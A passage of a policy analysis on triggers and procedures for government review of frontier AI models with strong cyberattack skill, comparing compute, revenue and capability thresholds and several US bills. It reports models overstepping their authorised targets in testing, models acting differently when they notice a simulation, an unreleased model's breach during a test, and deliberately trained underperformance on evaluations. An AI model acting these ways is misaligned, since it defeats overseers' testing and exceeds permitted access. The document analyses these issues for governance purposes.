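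OpenAI's own test ranked the models the other way. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better at staying within its limits. Astra is the stronger hacker, so its 0% probably wasn't due to inability. Perhaps it respects limits in situations like the ones OpenAI tested and oversteps them in others. AISI also warns that a model may behave differently when it notices that it is in a simulation.

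An agency that wants to know whether a model will stay within its instructions therefore has to test that separately, in several kinds of situation.

### Evidence that would connect scores to harm

Running the same range with and without a security team defending it would be useful. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 undefended runs but only 3 of 12 defended ones, the difference would give a rough idea of how much protection a good team provides. AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in Zero Energy and to start models both outside and inside the network, which should show how well they can break in and what they do afterwards. AISI has not yet measured how much the models would help a human attacker.

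Software makers could record how many of the flaws a model reports become working exploits against the finished product. Mozilla has good reasons to spend its time fixing flaws instead, but a sample of 30 would be enough to show whether nearly all or hardly any of them are exploitable.

Investigations of real incidents would have to determine which model was involved, which safeguards were active and how much human help the model had. METR wants independent investigators to establish most of these facts, and also whether the developer's training encouraged the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months and suggests narrower ones to get the basic facts published sooner.

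With enough such records, an agency could check whether attacks that use models above its cut-off cause serious damage more often. Suppose 20 of 200 known attempts using models above the cut-off caused serious damage, compared with 5 of 200 using models below it. This would be some evidence that the cut-off separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones. The agency would still have to consider whether better attackers choose better models. It would also need reports of failed attacks, which victims may never notice and have little reason to publicise.

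## Should cyber skill be the only trigger?

Cyber skill works well as one trigger for review but badly as the only one. A cyber-only trigger leaves out models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and the version in Executive Order 14409 also leaves out models that a developer never releases. Most other AI laws and proposals select models or developers by computing power or money, then require the developers to address several dangers.

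### What other laws and proposals use

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the cut-off was a thousand times lower. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also apply the label to a model below the cut-off, after considering factors such as its test results and its number of business users. Developers that follow the accompanying code of practice assess each systemic-risk model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

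California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue as triggers. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to California's law. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, lists Illinois, whose law is SB 315, as the third state to have passed AI oversight rules.

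In July, Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a federal bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which measures computing by its price rather than by the number of operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes another combination, which counts research spending as an alternative to revenue.

| Rule | Trigger | Cut-off | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
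| Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Training compute | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequences | Report training plans and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁵ operations; none for designation | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| EU code of practice (2025) | As in the Act | As in the Act | Assess four listed dangers, including cyber offence |
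| California, SB 53 (2025) | Training compute and revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Training compute and revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Computing cost and revenue | $100 million, and $500 million from the system in the previous year | Be able to shut the system down, report incidents within 15 days |
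| Anthropic's framework (proposed) | Training compute, plus revenue or research spending | 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research | Test models, publish safety plans, accept outside evaluation |

In October 2026 Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on its framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model under the draft only if it could foresee an imminent disaster that would cause losses above $1 billion or kill or badly hurt over 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's definition of catastrophic risk, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, uses the same two figures.

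The draft therefore sets a much higher trigger for stopping a model than for testing one. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed has caused harm on that scale. Officials could act before such an incident because the condition concerns foreseeable harm, but they would have to forecast the damage, and the experts who tried to do that for ransomware disagreed widely.

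Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### The case for a cyber trigger alone

A government can measure cyber skill more easily than the other dangers on these lists. Programs can score many cyber tests cheaply, whereas biology tests need human volunteers and substitutes for the real task. Loss of control seems even harder to measure, since AISI and OpenAI reached opposite findings on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its limits.

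A cyber trigger also spares companies from review if their models have nothing to do with hacking. Under a compute trigger, a developer that trained an enormous model for translation software would face the same review as a company whose model breaks into browsers.

This advantage may not last, because the skills that make a model a good programmer also help it find and exploit flaws. Every leading general-purpose model now has substantial cyber skill, and AISI estimated in July that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind. A fixed cut-off that covers only the best model in January may cover most serious competitors by the following winter. The trigger would then affect more than a few companies while still measuring only one danger.

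The remaining argument for a cyber-only trigger is expertise. The National Security Agency employs people who break into computers and people who defend them, so it can judge a model's attacks. A broader trigger would also require biologists and specialists in how models misbehave, probably from several agencies that might disagree. That would make oversight harder, but the government could build on the work of CAISI, which already covers biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks.

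### What a cyber trigger misses

A cyber-only trigger can miss models that may pose other risks. OpenAI added biological safeguards to new models in 2025 but did not treat any model as High in cyber until February 2026. A government that reviewed only models at the High cyber level would have passed over every model OpenAI released in 2025.

Today the same trigger would cover more of the general-purpose models that are dangerous in biology, because the strongest models are good at both hacking and biology. But this depends on the two skills continuing to rise together, and the trigger would not cover a specialised biology model that can't hack. In *Locked Down*, the commentator Leicht points out that leading developers are now applying techniques they refined on software engineering to the life sciences, so biological skill may grow faster than it has so far.

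A cyber trigger works better for loss of control. A model that tries to escape monitoring, or ignores its limits, has to get past computer security to do much damage. OpenAI's policy therefore requires safeguards against misalignment for a model at the High cyber level. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* treats the Hugging Face breach as a combination of two risks, dangerous capability and behaviour nobody intended. Cyber skill is a reasonable way to find the models whose misbehaviour would matter most, provided examiners then test how those models behave.

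### When "cybersecurity" replaces the argument

In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, the legal scholars Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) welcome Congress's new interest in frontier AI but warn that "cybersecurity" can become a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices. They note that the bills before Congress give power to very different parties. Lieu and Moran would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt a model, Senator John Kennedy's rival "kill switch" bill would leave that power with private actors, and the FRONTIER Act relies on the Commerce Department and independent auditors. Calling AI a cybersecurity problem makes Homeland Security or the NSA look like the obvious choice to oversee it before anyone has argued for either agency.

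Fidler developed the general idea in an earlier paper, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*. She argues that once policymakers label a problem as cybersecurity, the label seems to outweigh competing considerations. The label also encourages people to defer to specialists, which makes it harder for the public to see who made the choices and why.

De Mooy's examples include misinformation, antitrust and children's use of social media, none of which is mainly about breaking into computers. A model that writes working exploits is clearly a cybersecurity problem, so the objection is weak against using cyber skill to choose models for testing. It is stronger against what happens after a model crosses the threshold, when US officials and the developer choose which companies get the model early. That choice affects competition, and the NSA's knowledge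 of hacking doesn't help much with it. De Mooy calls the list of organisations with early access industrial policy without accountability.

*Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* (Komaitis, 2026) gives some historical support for this worry. Komaitis writes that governments often overstated security risks to justify more control over the internet, but that AI may now have given them something real to fear. He cites Google's recent disclosure of what appears to be one of the first cases of hackers using AI to find and weaponise a previously unknown flaw.

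A broad trigger would not necessarily solve the problem, because officials could just as easily cite "national security" or "catastrophic risk" instead of making an argument. A narrow cyber test at least gives them a specific claim to defend. The August briefings reportedly described a covered model as one that poses "national security risks", without defining those risks. If that is the working definition, the US framework is as vague as a broad trigger and still may not cover biology.

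### Compute and money

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training begins, so it can tell the government months before there is a finished model to test. The government can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. Revenue is even easier to check, since companies already have accountants and auditors. Unlike the results of a cyber capability test, neither figure depends on how hard a tester tries.

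Compute was a better guide to danger when developers improved their models mainly by making them larger. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from training after the main run, especially in reasoning. De Mooy lists three weaknesses of compute thresholds: developers can arrange their training to stay under the threshold, better methods let them get the same skill from less compute, and later training can add dangerous abilities without pushing the total over the threshold. California closes part of this gap by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic concedes in its framework that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a capability threshold may make sense over time.

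The Kill Switch Act sets its cut-off by the price of the computing. As computing gets cheaper, a cut-off in dollars permits more of it, while a cut-off in operations stays fixed and covers more developers each year. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The bill's $100 million would buy 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which lies between the European and Californian cut-offs. If the price halved, the same money would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The bill makes some allowance for falling prices by having the Secretary of Homeland Security revise its definitions annually. The Secretary must consider, among other things, what the systems can do and how developers distribute them.

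A company's revenue shows whether it can afford lawyers and safety staff, but has almost nothing to do with how dangerous its models are. A cut-off of $500 million protects small firms from duties they couldn't meet. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget calls the bill's figure very high and expects few companies to reach it. A revenue cut-off would also miss a start-up that spent billions of dollars on a powerful model before it had any customers. Anthropic's alternative condition, $1 billion a year in research spending, would cover it.

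The laws also count revenue differently. California counts everything that a developer and its affiliates earn, so a supermarket chain that trained a very large model would easily meet the revenue threshold. The Kill Switch Act counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means revenue from the individual model, the bill could not cover a model released in September 2026 until January 2027, and then only if the model had earned $500 million in its first four months. If it means revenue from all of a developer's large systems together, a company such as OpenAI would be covered from the day it released the model. Congress would need to clarify which it means.

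### Five invented models

The small country in the earlier example has an AI office that can examine four models a year, and its cyber cut-off is 30 of 50 hacking exercises. Five models are due to finish training there this year. The last column gives the truth about each model, which the office doesn't know.

| Model | Training compute | Developer's AI revenue | Exercises solved | Who can use it | Dangerous? |
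|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large general model | 3 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion | 22 | Paying customers | No |
| Small hacking model | 10²⁴ | $20 million | 37 | Paying customers | Yes (cyber) |
| Biology model | 5 × 10²⁴ | $60 million | 3 | Paying customers | Yes (biology) |
| Open-weight follower | 6 × 10²⁵ | $90 million | 33 | Anyone | Yes (cyber) |
| Internal model | 6 × 10²⁶ | $4 billion | 44 | The developer's staff | Yes (cyber, loss of control) |

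The biology model was trained mostly on DNA and protein sequences. An earlier version of the large general model, which counts as the same system, earned more than $500 million last year. The next table applies each trigger exactly as worded and assumes that officials add no models at their discretion.

| Trigger | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
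| 30 exercises, tested before release | Hacking, follower | Biology, internal | None |
| 10²⁵ operations, counted after training | Follower, internal | Hacking, biology | General |
| 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological sequences | Biology, internal | Hacking, follower | General |
| 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Internal | Hacking, biology, follower | General |
| $100 million in compute and $500 million from a system offered to others | None | All four | General |

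The cyber trigger does best here, catching two dangerous models with no false triggers. If the office tested models before internal use as well as before release, it would also catch the internal model and miss only the biology model. This would help more than any adjustment to the cut-off of 30.

The last row uses the Kill Switch Act's conditions, which do very badly. The comparison is partly unfair, because Lieu and Moran wrote the bill so that companies could turn off widely used systems, not to choose models for review before release. But the conditions cover only the harmless model, so even the shutdown power would be of little use to this country.

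I chose these five models to expose the weaknesses of each trigger, so the numbers of misses are not error rates.

In practice, dangerous models may be distributed very differently. The models that led US officials to intervene in June 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both have billions of dollars in revenue and almost certainly enough compute to pass any of these cut-offs. A government that had used compute and money as triggers that spring would have reviewed the right developers.

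The open-weight follower shows how much a trigger's coverage depends on its exemptions. Uren (2026) argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier and made the debate over Mythos moot. AISI's estimate a month later suggests a gap of a few months, which is short but makes Uren's claim too strong. Under the definition that US officials reportedly gave companies in August, the follower would be exempt because anyone can download it. Of the four dangerous models, the definition could then still cover only the small hacking model, and officials might not consider that one "state-of-the-art".

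### Release or internal use

Internal models are the hardest case for a trigger that applies at release. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach came from an unreleased model that OpenAI was using in a test. A government that waited until OpenAI offered the model to customers would have acted only after the breach.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that the Kill Switch Act would not have covered the breach either. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but a draft with both limits dates from 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, so they probably did not have this kind of accident in mind. The bill was still in committee in late November.

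The testing exclusion makes sense because testers deliberately provoke models into misbehaving, and requiring developers to report every case would overwhelm the government with reports. Congress could keep the exclusion for incidents that stay inside the test environment and drop it for any that reach someone else's computers.

California goes further on internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own use of a model, and large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the risks they find from that use. Europe's rules are less clear on this because most of the AI Act's duties concern models on the market. But a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which can happen before training ends.

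A trigger at internal use also has a drawback. Developers produce many versions of a model during training, and examining each one for three weeks would halt research. A more practical trigger is the first time staff let a model act as an agent with access to tools and a network, because it could then start to do damage by itself.

Someone has to run a hacking test to get a cyber score, so the score can't trigger precautions for the test itself. The accident at OpenAI happened during a hacking test. Developers know a model's training compute in advance, so a compute threshold can trigger precautions before the test. A government could require developers to properly isolate and monitor any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations before testing its cyber skill, then relax the requirement if the model did poorly.

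### A broad screen, then a test

Compute is most useful as a quick first screen for choosing which models to test, with the test results determining what happens to those models. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by secret tests. Developers would know in advance that officials would examine their model, but not which questions the tests would include. She compares this to export controls, where the government publishes cut-offs such as the length of an encryption key but keeps its assessment methods classified.

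Suppose that four of the sixty models released in the small country each year are dangerous. The screen picks out 90% of the dangerous models and 25% of the harmless ones, while the tests pick out 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. If the two stages make their mistakes independently, the office can expect these yearly averages:

| Approach | Models tested | Full examinations | Dangerous models missed |
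|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 0 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| Test every model | 60 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Screen, then test | 17.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 |

Using both stages brings the number of examinations close to the four that the office can manage. It also doubles the number of dangerous models that are missed, because both stages have to flag a model. The screen should therefore have a low threshold. A harmless model that it flags only has to take a test, which is a much smaller burden than a three-week delay.

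The screen for cyber skill could be very loose. At AISI's prices, five runs of its short tasks and 100 attempts at its simulated company network would cost about $12,000 per model. Testing all sixty models that way would cost roughly $720,000 a year in computing, compared with about $210,000 for the 17.6 that pass the screen. Staff and secure access to the models would cost more, but a national government could afford the difference. Biology trials with human participants take far more time and money, so the office needs a screen for biology mainly to decide which few models justify a trial.

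A compute screen would still miss the small hacking model and the invented biology model, so the office needs other ways to select models for testing. It could include any model that a developer builds or advertises for security work. For biology, it could copy the lower cut-off in Executive Order 14110, which would have covered that model. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, but only if its officials hear about them.

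Random checks would help with models that nobody has heard about. If the office tested ten of the roughly 42 models below the screen each year, it would have about a one in five chance of catching any particular dangerous one. That is low, but a developer that deliberately stayed just under the compute limit could no longer count on avoiding detection.

The office would have to update both stages as methods improve. Neither stage would measure what models can do together, and De Mooy warns that important capabilities increasingly come from systems of interacting models. Such a system carried out the Hugging Face attack, so the tests should include groups of agents, at least for the strongest models.

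The response to the tests should depend on which danger they reveal. Giving defenders early access makes sense when a model is good at finding flaws. Giving a hundred trusted companies a model that can design dangerous pathogens has no comparable benefit. The office would do better to restrict access to that model and check its safeguards, even if the model did poorly on the hacking exercises.

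## Who should decide that a model has crossed the line, and should review be mandatory?

Under the June order, developers volunteer for review, the NSA director decides which models are covered, and the criteria are classified. By early December 2026, members of Congress had written at least four bills that would require some form of outside oversight. The bills differ on who should examine a model and how much power the examiner should have over its release.

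### Voluntary or mandatory

The best argument for a voluntary system is speed. Trump signed the order on 2 June, and two months later the White House said the framework was ready. A law would take longer to take effect, even after Congress passed it. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members, would not apply until 18 months after enactment. If the best models' cyber time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, they will grow about 14-fold during those 18 months.

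Willing developers may also be more useful to testers, who need their help to switch off safeguards and get the model's best performance. A law can make a company hand over its model, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers mention that the model does better with different tools.

Agencies can also change a voluntary scheme quickly. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for mandatory oversight, a new threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after the Commerce Department published it. The department could raise the bill's thresholds for computing power and money, but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

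But a voluntary scheme can't cover a developer that declines to take part, and competition gives every developer a reason to decline. Suppose two rivals are about to release similar models and a review takes 30 days. If only one agrees to a review, the other can release its model a month earlier. Each might prefer that both models were reviewed and still skip its own review for fear of being the only one to wait. A mandatory review would remove that fear by delaying both equally.

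Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made this argument in October, saying that companies that put safety first risk falling behind and that the industry faces a "collective action problem" (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations had written to Senate leaders with a similar complaint. They welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments but said these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

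No leading American developer is known to have refused a review under the order. This is weak evidence for the voluntary approach, because the companies probably did not feel free to refuse after the suspension of Anthropic's models. The law firm Ropes & Gray also describes a slower pressure, in which joining a voluntary scheme tends to become the expected standard of care once most of an industry has done so. A company that stayed out could then look careless if its model later did harm.

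If developers have little real choice anyway, a law could protect them as well as the public. It could set a deadline, require officials to give reasons and provide an appeal, none of which Anthropic had in June. The companies have asked for legislation. OpenAI called for mandatory testing when the order came out. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models. Their support doesn't prove that the rules would be fair, because both companies can afford to comply more easily than a small rival can, but it makes a mandate less likely to end their cooperation.

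The case for mandatory testing is stronger than the case for mandatory approval. Testing delays a release by a few weeks at most, and by less if officials test alongside the developer, while a refusal can prevent the release altogether. The voluntary scheme is still useful in the meantime, because a law would take a year or more to work.

### Review as a condition of government contracts

In May 2026, before the order, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a middle course in which the administration would test new models for skill at cyberattacks and weapons development, and give government contracts only to companies whose models passed. Cyprus Mail reports that the requirement would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead the work, and Congress would create a permanent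 office in the Commerce Department to enforce the rules.

A government can usually set conditions on what it buys more easily than it can regulate what everyone else buys. A developer that objects can give up the government's business and keep selling to the public. That makes such a condition milder than a license requirement, and probably easier to defend in court than the export-control letter Anthropic received.

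How well it works to make review a condition of federal contracts depends on how much the developer sells to the government. Suppose a 30-day review would cost a company $300 million in delayed sales, and its federal contracts bring in $200 million a year. It would be $100 million better off skipping the review and losing the contracts for a year. If its contracts brought in $1 billion a year, it would submit. A start-up with no federal customers or a developer that gives its model away would lose nothing by declining.

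The condition could still influence companies that sell little to the government. Ropes & Gray cites California's certification scheme for AI vendors as an example of how a purchasing standard can shape what other customers expect. A bank might refuse to buy a model that failed the federal test or that its developer never submitted.

Officials could also use contracts to punish a company for reasons unrelated to the review. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) quotes a social media post by Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, that his department had "kicked @AnthropicAI out of our building—forever". A company excluded in this way has little reason to pass a test to win Pentagon contracts. The proposal would therefore need a rule that any company that passes the review remains eligible, whatever officials think of it.

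### Who should run the tests

A developer can test its own model earliest and most cheaply, and it knows best how to get good performance out of it. It also has an obvious conflict of interest, though OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical even though that was bad for business. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the first judgment to developers. A large developer would choose its own risk thresholds, publish them in a safety framework and assess its models against them. It would also have to hire an auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework.

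For the very largest developers, the bill adds an assessment by a private "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a license, the organization would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods. The department would have to revoke the license if those methods became obsolete. It would also have to revoke it if models the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe, unless the organization had already reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

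The threat of losing its license gives a verifier a reason to be strict. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might stay in business for years before anything proved it wrong. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) reports that licensed verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. Losing the license would therefore be the main penalty for careless work.

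The verifier's task is also partly political. The bill counts protection as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so someone at a private firm would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Testers can help estimate both, but elected officials or the regulators they appoint should decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit.

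Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, made a more practical objection in November, saying that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review, according to MeriTalk. Clearances matter because the most realistic cyber tests might use flaws and attack methods that the government keeps secret.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for mandatory testing, argues that with only about five frontier developers to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems right for the final test before release. Private testers such as Irregular and METR already have experience that the government should use, but they can contribute it without making the official decision.

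CAISI is the obvious civilian candidate because it already tests the main American developers' models, but its position in government is weak. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorized it. A House draft in June would have authorized it and provided $100 million a year for three years. Until such a bill passes, a Commerce Secretary can reorganize CAISI or change its instructions without asking Congress.

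The Commerce Department has its own conflicts of interest because it both promotes American industry and regulates exports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats began investigating in November whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had influenced his decisions about chip exports. Civilian status alone doesn't make an agency independent, so its director would need some protection against dismissal for an unwelcome result.

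The NSA has the strongest claim to expertise. Its staff have security clearances and know things about foreign hackers that CAISI may not. But it also has a conflict of interest that no private auditor has, because it collects intelligence by breaking into systems. If a submitted model found an unknown flaw in a phone used worldwide, one part of the agency would want the manufacturer to fix it and another might want to exploit it.

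Developers and governments abroad have reason to worry about NSA review. Ropes & Gray warn that a foreign developer could face trouble at home for handing its model to an American intelligence agency, and Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems. A British hospital choosing an American model would probably give more weight to a public report from a civilian tester than to a classified NSA report it could not read.

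Gottheimer's own bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the NSA judge whether a model could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. The case for putting the agency in charge is much weaker for those weapons, because skill at hacking doesn't qualify it to assess them.

Other proposals give civilian agencies the lead. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would have the Commerce Department set capability thresholds after consulting developers, academics, cybersecurity experts and national security officials. Those thresholds would determine who must report incidents, not who needs a review, but the same procedure could be used for both. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, outlined in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would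 have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write the standards, while government and independent experts do the testing.

The agencies that test a model don't also have to decide whether it has crossed the line. CAISI could run most of the tests, the NSA could add classified ones, and both could send their results to a civilian official who has to explain the decision. That official could use the NSA's knowledge without its director having the final word, as he does under the order. This would be slower than using one agency, and the two might disagree about a model. Any disagreement would be useful to know about, given how far two competent testers differed over Astra.

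### Secret or published criteria

Keeping a cyber test secret stops developers from training on the exercises. Hickok, who opposes the classified process, accepts that it also keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect.

A column in Semafor defends the White House's decision not to publish its framework in August. Critics had pointed out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The columnist replies that there is not yet much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify that an AI model is safe. He compares the present to the 1920s, when people could fly but decades of science and regulation still lay ahead. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help with cyber offence and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway.

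He is right that nobody should treat a completed review as a safety certificate. But the comparison with aviation supports publication more than secrecy, because immature tests have the most mistakes and outside researchers can't find mistakes in a test they know nothing about. The argument about a head start is sounder, but it justifies secrecy for an agency that wants early knowledge of a new weapon, not for one that wants the public to trust its judgment of a product.

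Secrecy also means that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, as Ropes & Gray note. They add that the public had no chance to comment on the criteria, though it normally can on federal standards. Hickok suspects that even the engineers who build a model might not learn its score if they lack a security clearance. And if the NSA director designated one company's model as covered but not a rival's equally skilled one, neither the company nor a journalist could tell whether the scores justified the decision. This gap is serious because the administration has quarrelled publicly with one of the developers.

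De Mooy's proposal to publish the threshold but keep the tests classified would remove much of this guesswork. The government would state which capabilities trigger a review, how strong the evidence must be and how the NSA director decides. Her precedent is export control, which has published cut-offs for encryption keys.

Key length is unusually well suited to a published limit. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all. Engineers choose the length when they design the product, and anyone who measures it later gets the same number. A company that wants to stay under the limit can use a shorter key.

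Developers can't precisely choose a model's cyber skill in advance, and its measured level depends on the test. If the government announced a cut-off without setting a token limit for the test, two careful developers could test the same model and disagree about whether they had to submit it for review.

Training compute is much more like key length, because a developer plans it beforehand and can count it afterwards. The precedent therefore supports De Mooy's other suggestion, a public screen based on compute, more than a public limit on hacking skill. But the government could make a skill limit nearly as predictable by publishing its testing rules and some practice exercises along with the cut-off. In the small country where the line is 30 exercises out of 50, a developer whose model solved 45 practice exercises would expect a review, and one whose model solved 8 would not. Only developers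 whose models scored near 30 would be unsure.

If the cut-off is published, a company might keep its model's hacking skill just below it to avoid a review. This would do little harm, because the government wants less dangerous models. It would be worse if the company trained the model to fail exercises it could solve. Keeping the cut-off secret would only partly prevent this, because a company that wanted to cheat could make the score very low. Testers have to catch such cheating by working harder to draw out the model's skill.

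The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to the exercises and detailed results. A foreign spy who learned that the threshold was a 20-hour simulated attack would still not know which flaws the NSA can detect. Britain's AISI already publishes its results on cyber ranges without revealing the solutions.

In June, however, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Hickok calls this censorship of a civilian body whose work is meant for the public. CAISI's July report covered a Chinese model. If the agency reported only on foreign models, it would do little to help American customers judge the ones they mostly use.

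De Mooy would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If a review led to a restriction, officials would have to announce it promptly and give the reason. Neither the figures nor the announcements would require anyone to reveal an exploit. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures could end the scheme unless Congress renewed it.

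### Deadlines and appeals

A mandatory review needs a time limit, or officials could block a model by never finishing the review. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the agency would have full access to the model and could extend the review once, by another 30 days. The developer could then generally release the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

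OpenAI's proposal for mandatory CAISI testing has a similar deadline but would not let the agency block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that such a requirement binds developers only as far as the agency can keep up with them.

Suppose five developers each submit six models a year, and a review takes 30 days, so one team can do 12 a year. Two teams could review 24 of the 30 models, and the other six would be released without review. More would go unreviewed if several developers submitted models in the same month, which competitors often have reason to do. Three teams could handle the yearly total, but not the busiest months.

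Updates would add to the reviewers' workload. Gottheimer's bill would require a developer to get a new review before deploying a substantially modified model. If officials counted every monthly update as substantial, each 30-day review would end at about the time the next one began. The FRONTIER Act defines the term for its own purposes as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters, that calls for a new risk assessment. A definition like that would exempt small updates, but if read narrowly, it could also exempt further training that made the model much better at hacking.

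Automatic release at the review deadline puts the pressure on the government, which can hire more testers, whereas automatic refusal would put it on the developer, which can't. That favors automatic release for most models, if Congress pays for enough staff. But automatic release is a poor rule for a model that has already done alarmingly well in testing by the deadline. In that case, De Mooy would let officials continue a restriction, but only if they named the law that allowed it and stated their reasons.

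She also lists the five ways a review could end: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get a written explanation, with cuts only for national security, and could appeal to a different government authority.

Appeals are of limited use when a dispute ends within weeks. The controls on Anthropic's models ended a week after a customer sued over them. Anthropic's draft bill would therefore require a court's decision before a model is halted. According to Baker Botts, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. This protects developers well, but it could delay a halt by days in an emergency, and the judge would depend on the same technical evidence that experts disagree about.

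A better balance might be to let an official stop a model immediately for perhaps ten days, after which the government would have to persuade a judge to extend the order. Ten days is long enough to repeat most cyber tests and short enough that a mistaken order wouldn't ruin a large company.

### The bills before Congress

The four bills divide these powers differently. The FRONTIER Act has two rows here because Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of its two authors, revised it in November.

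| Bill | Who or what it covers | Who examines | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | NSA | Review before release; carry out the NSA's recommendations | Introduced in the House on 10 November; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for richer developers | Auditors; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Publish and follow a safety framework | Introduced in the House on 23 July; in committee |
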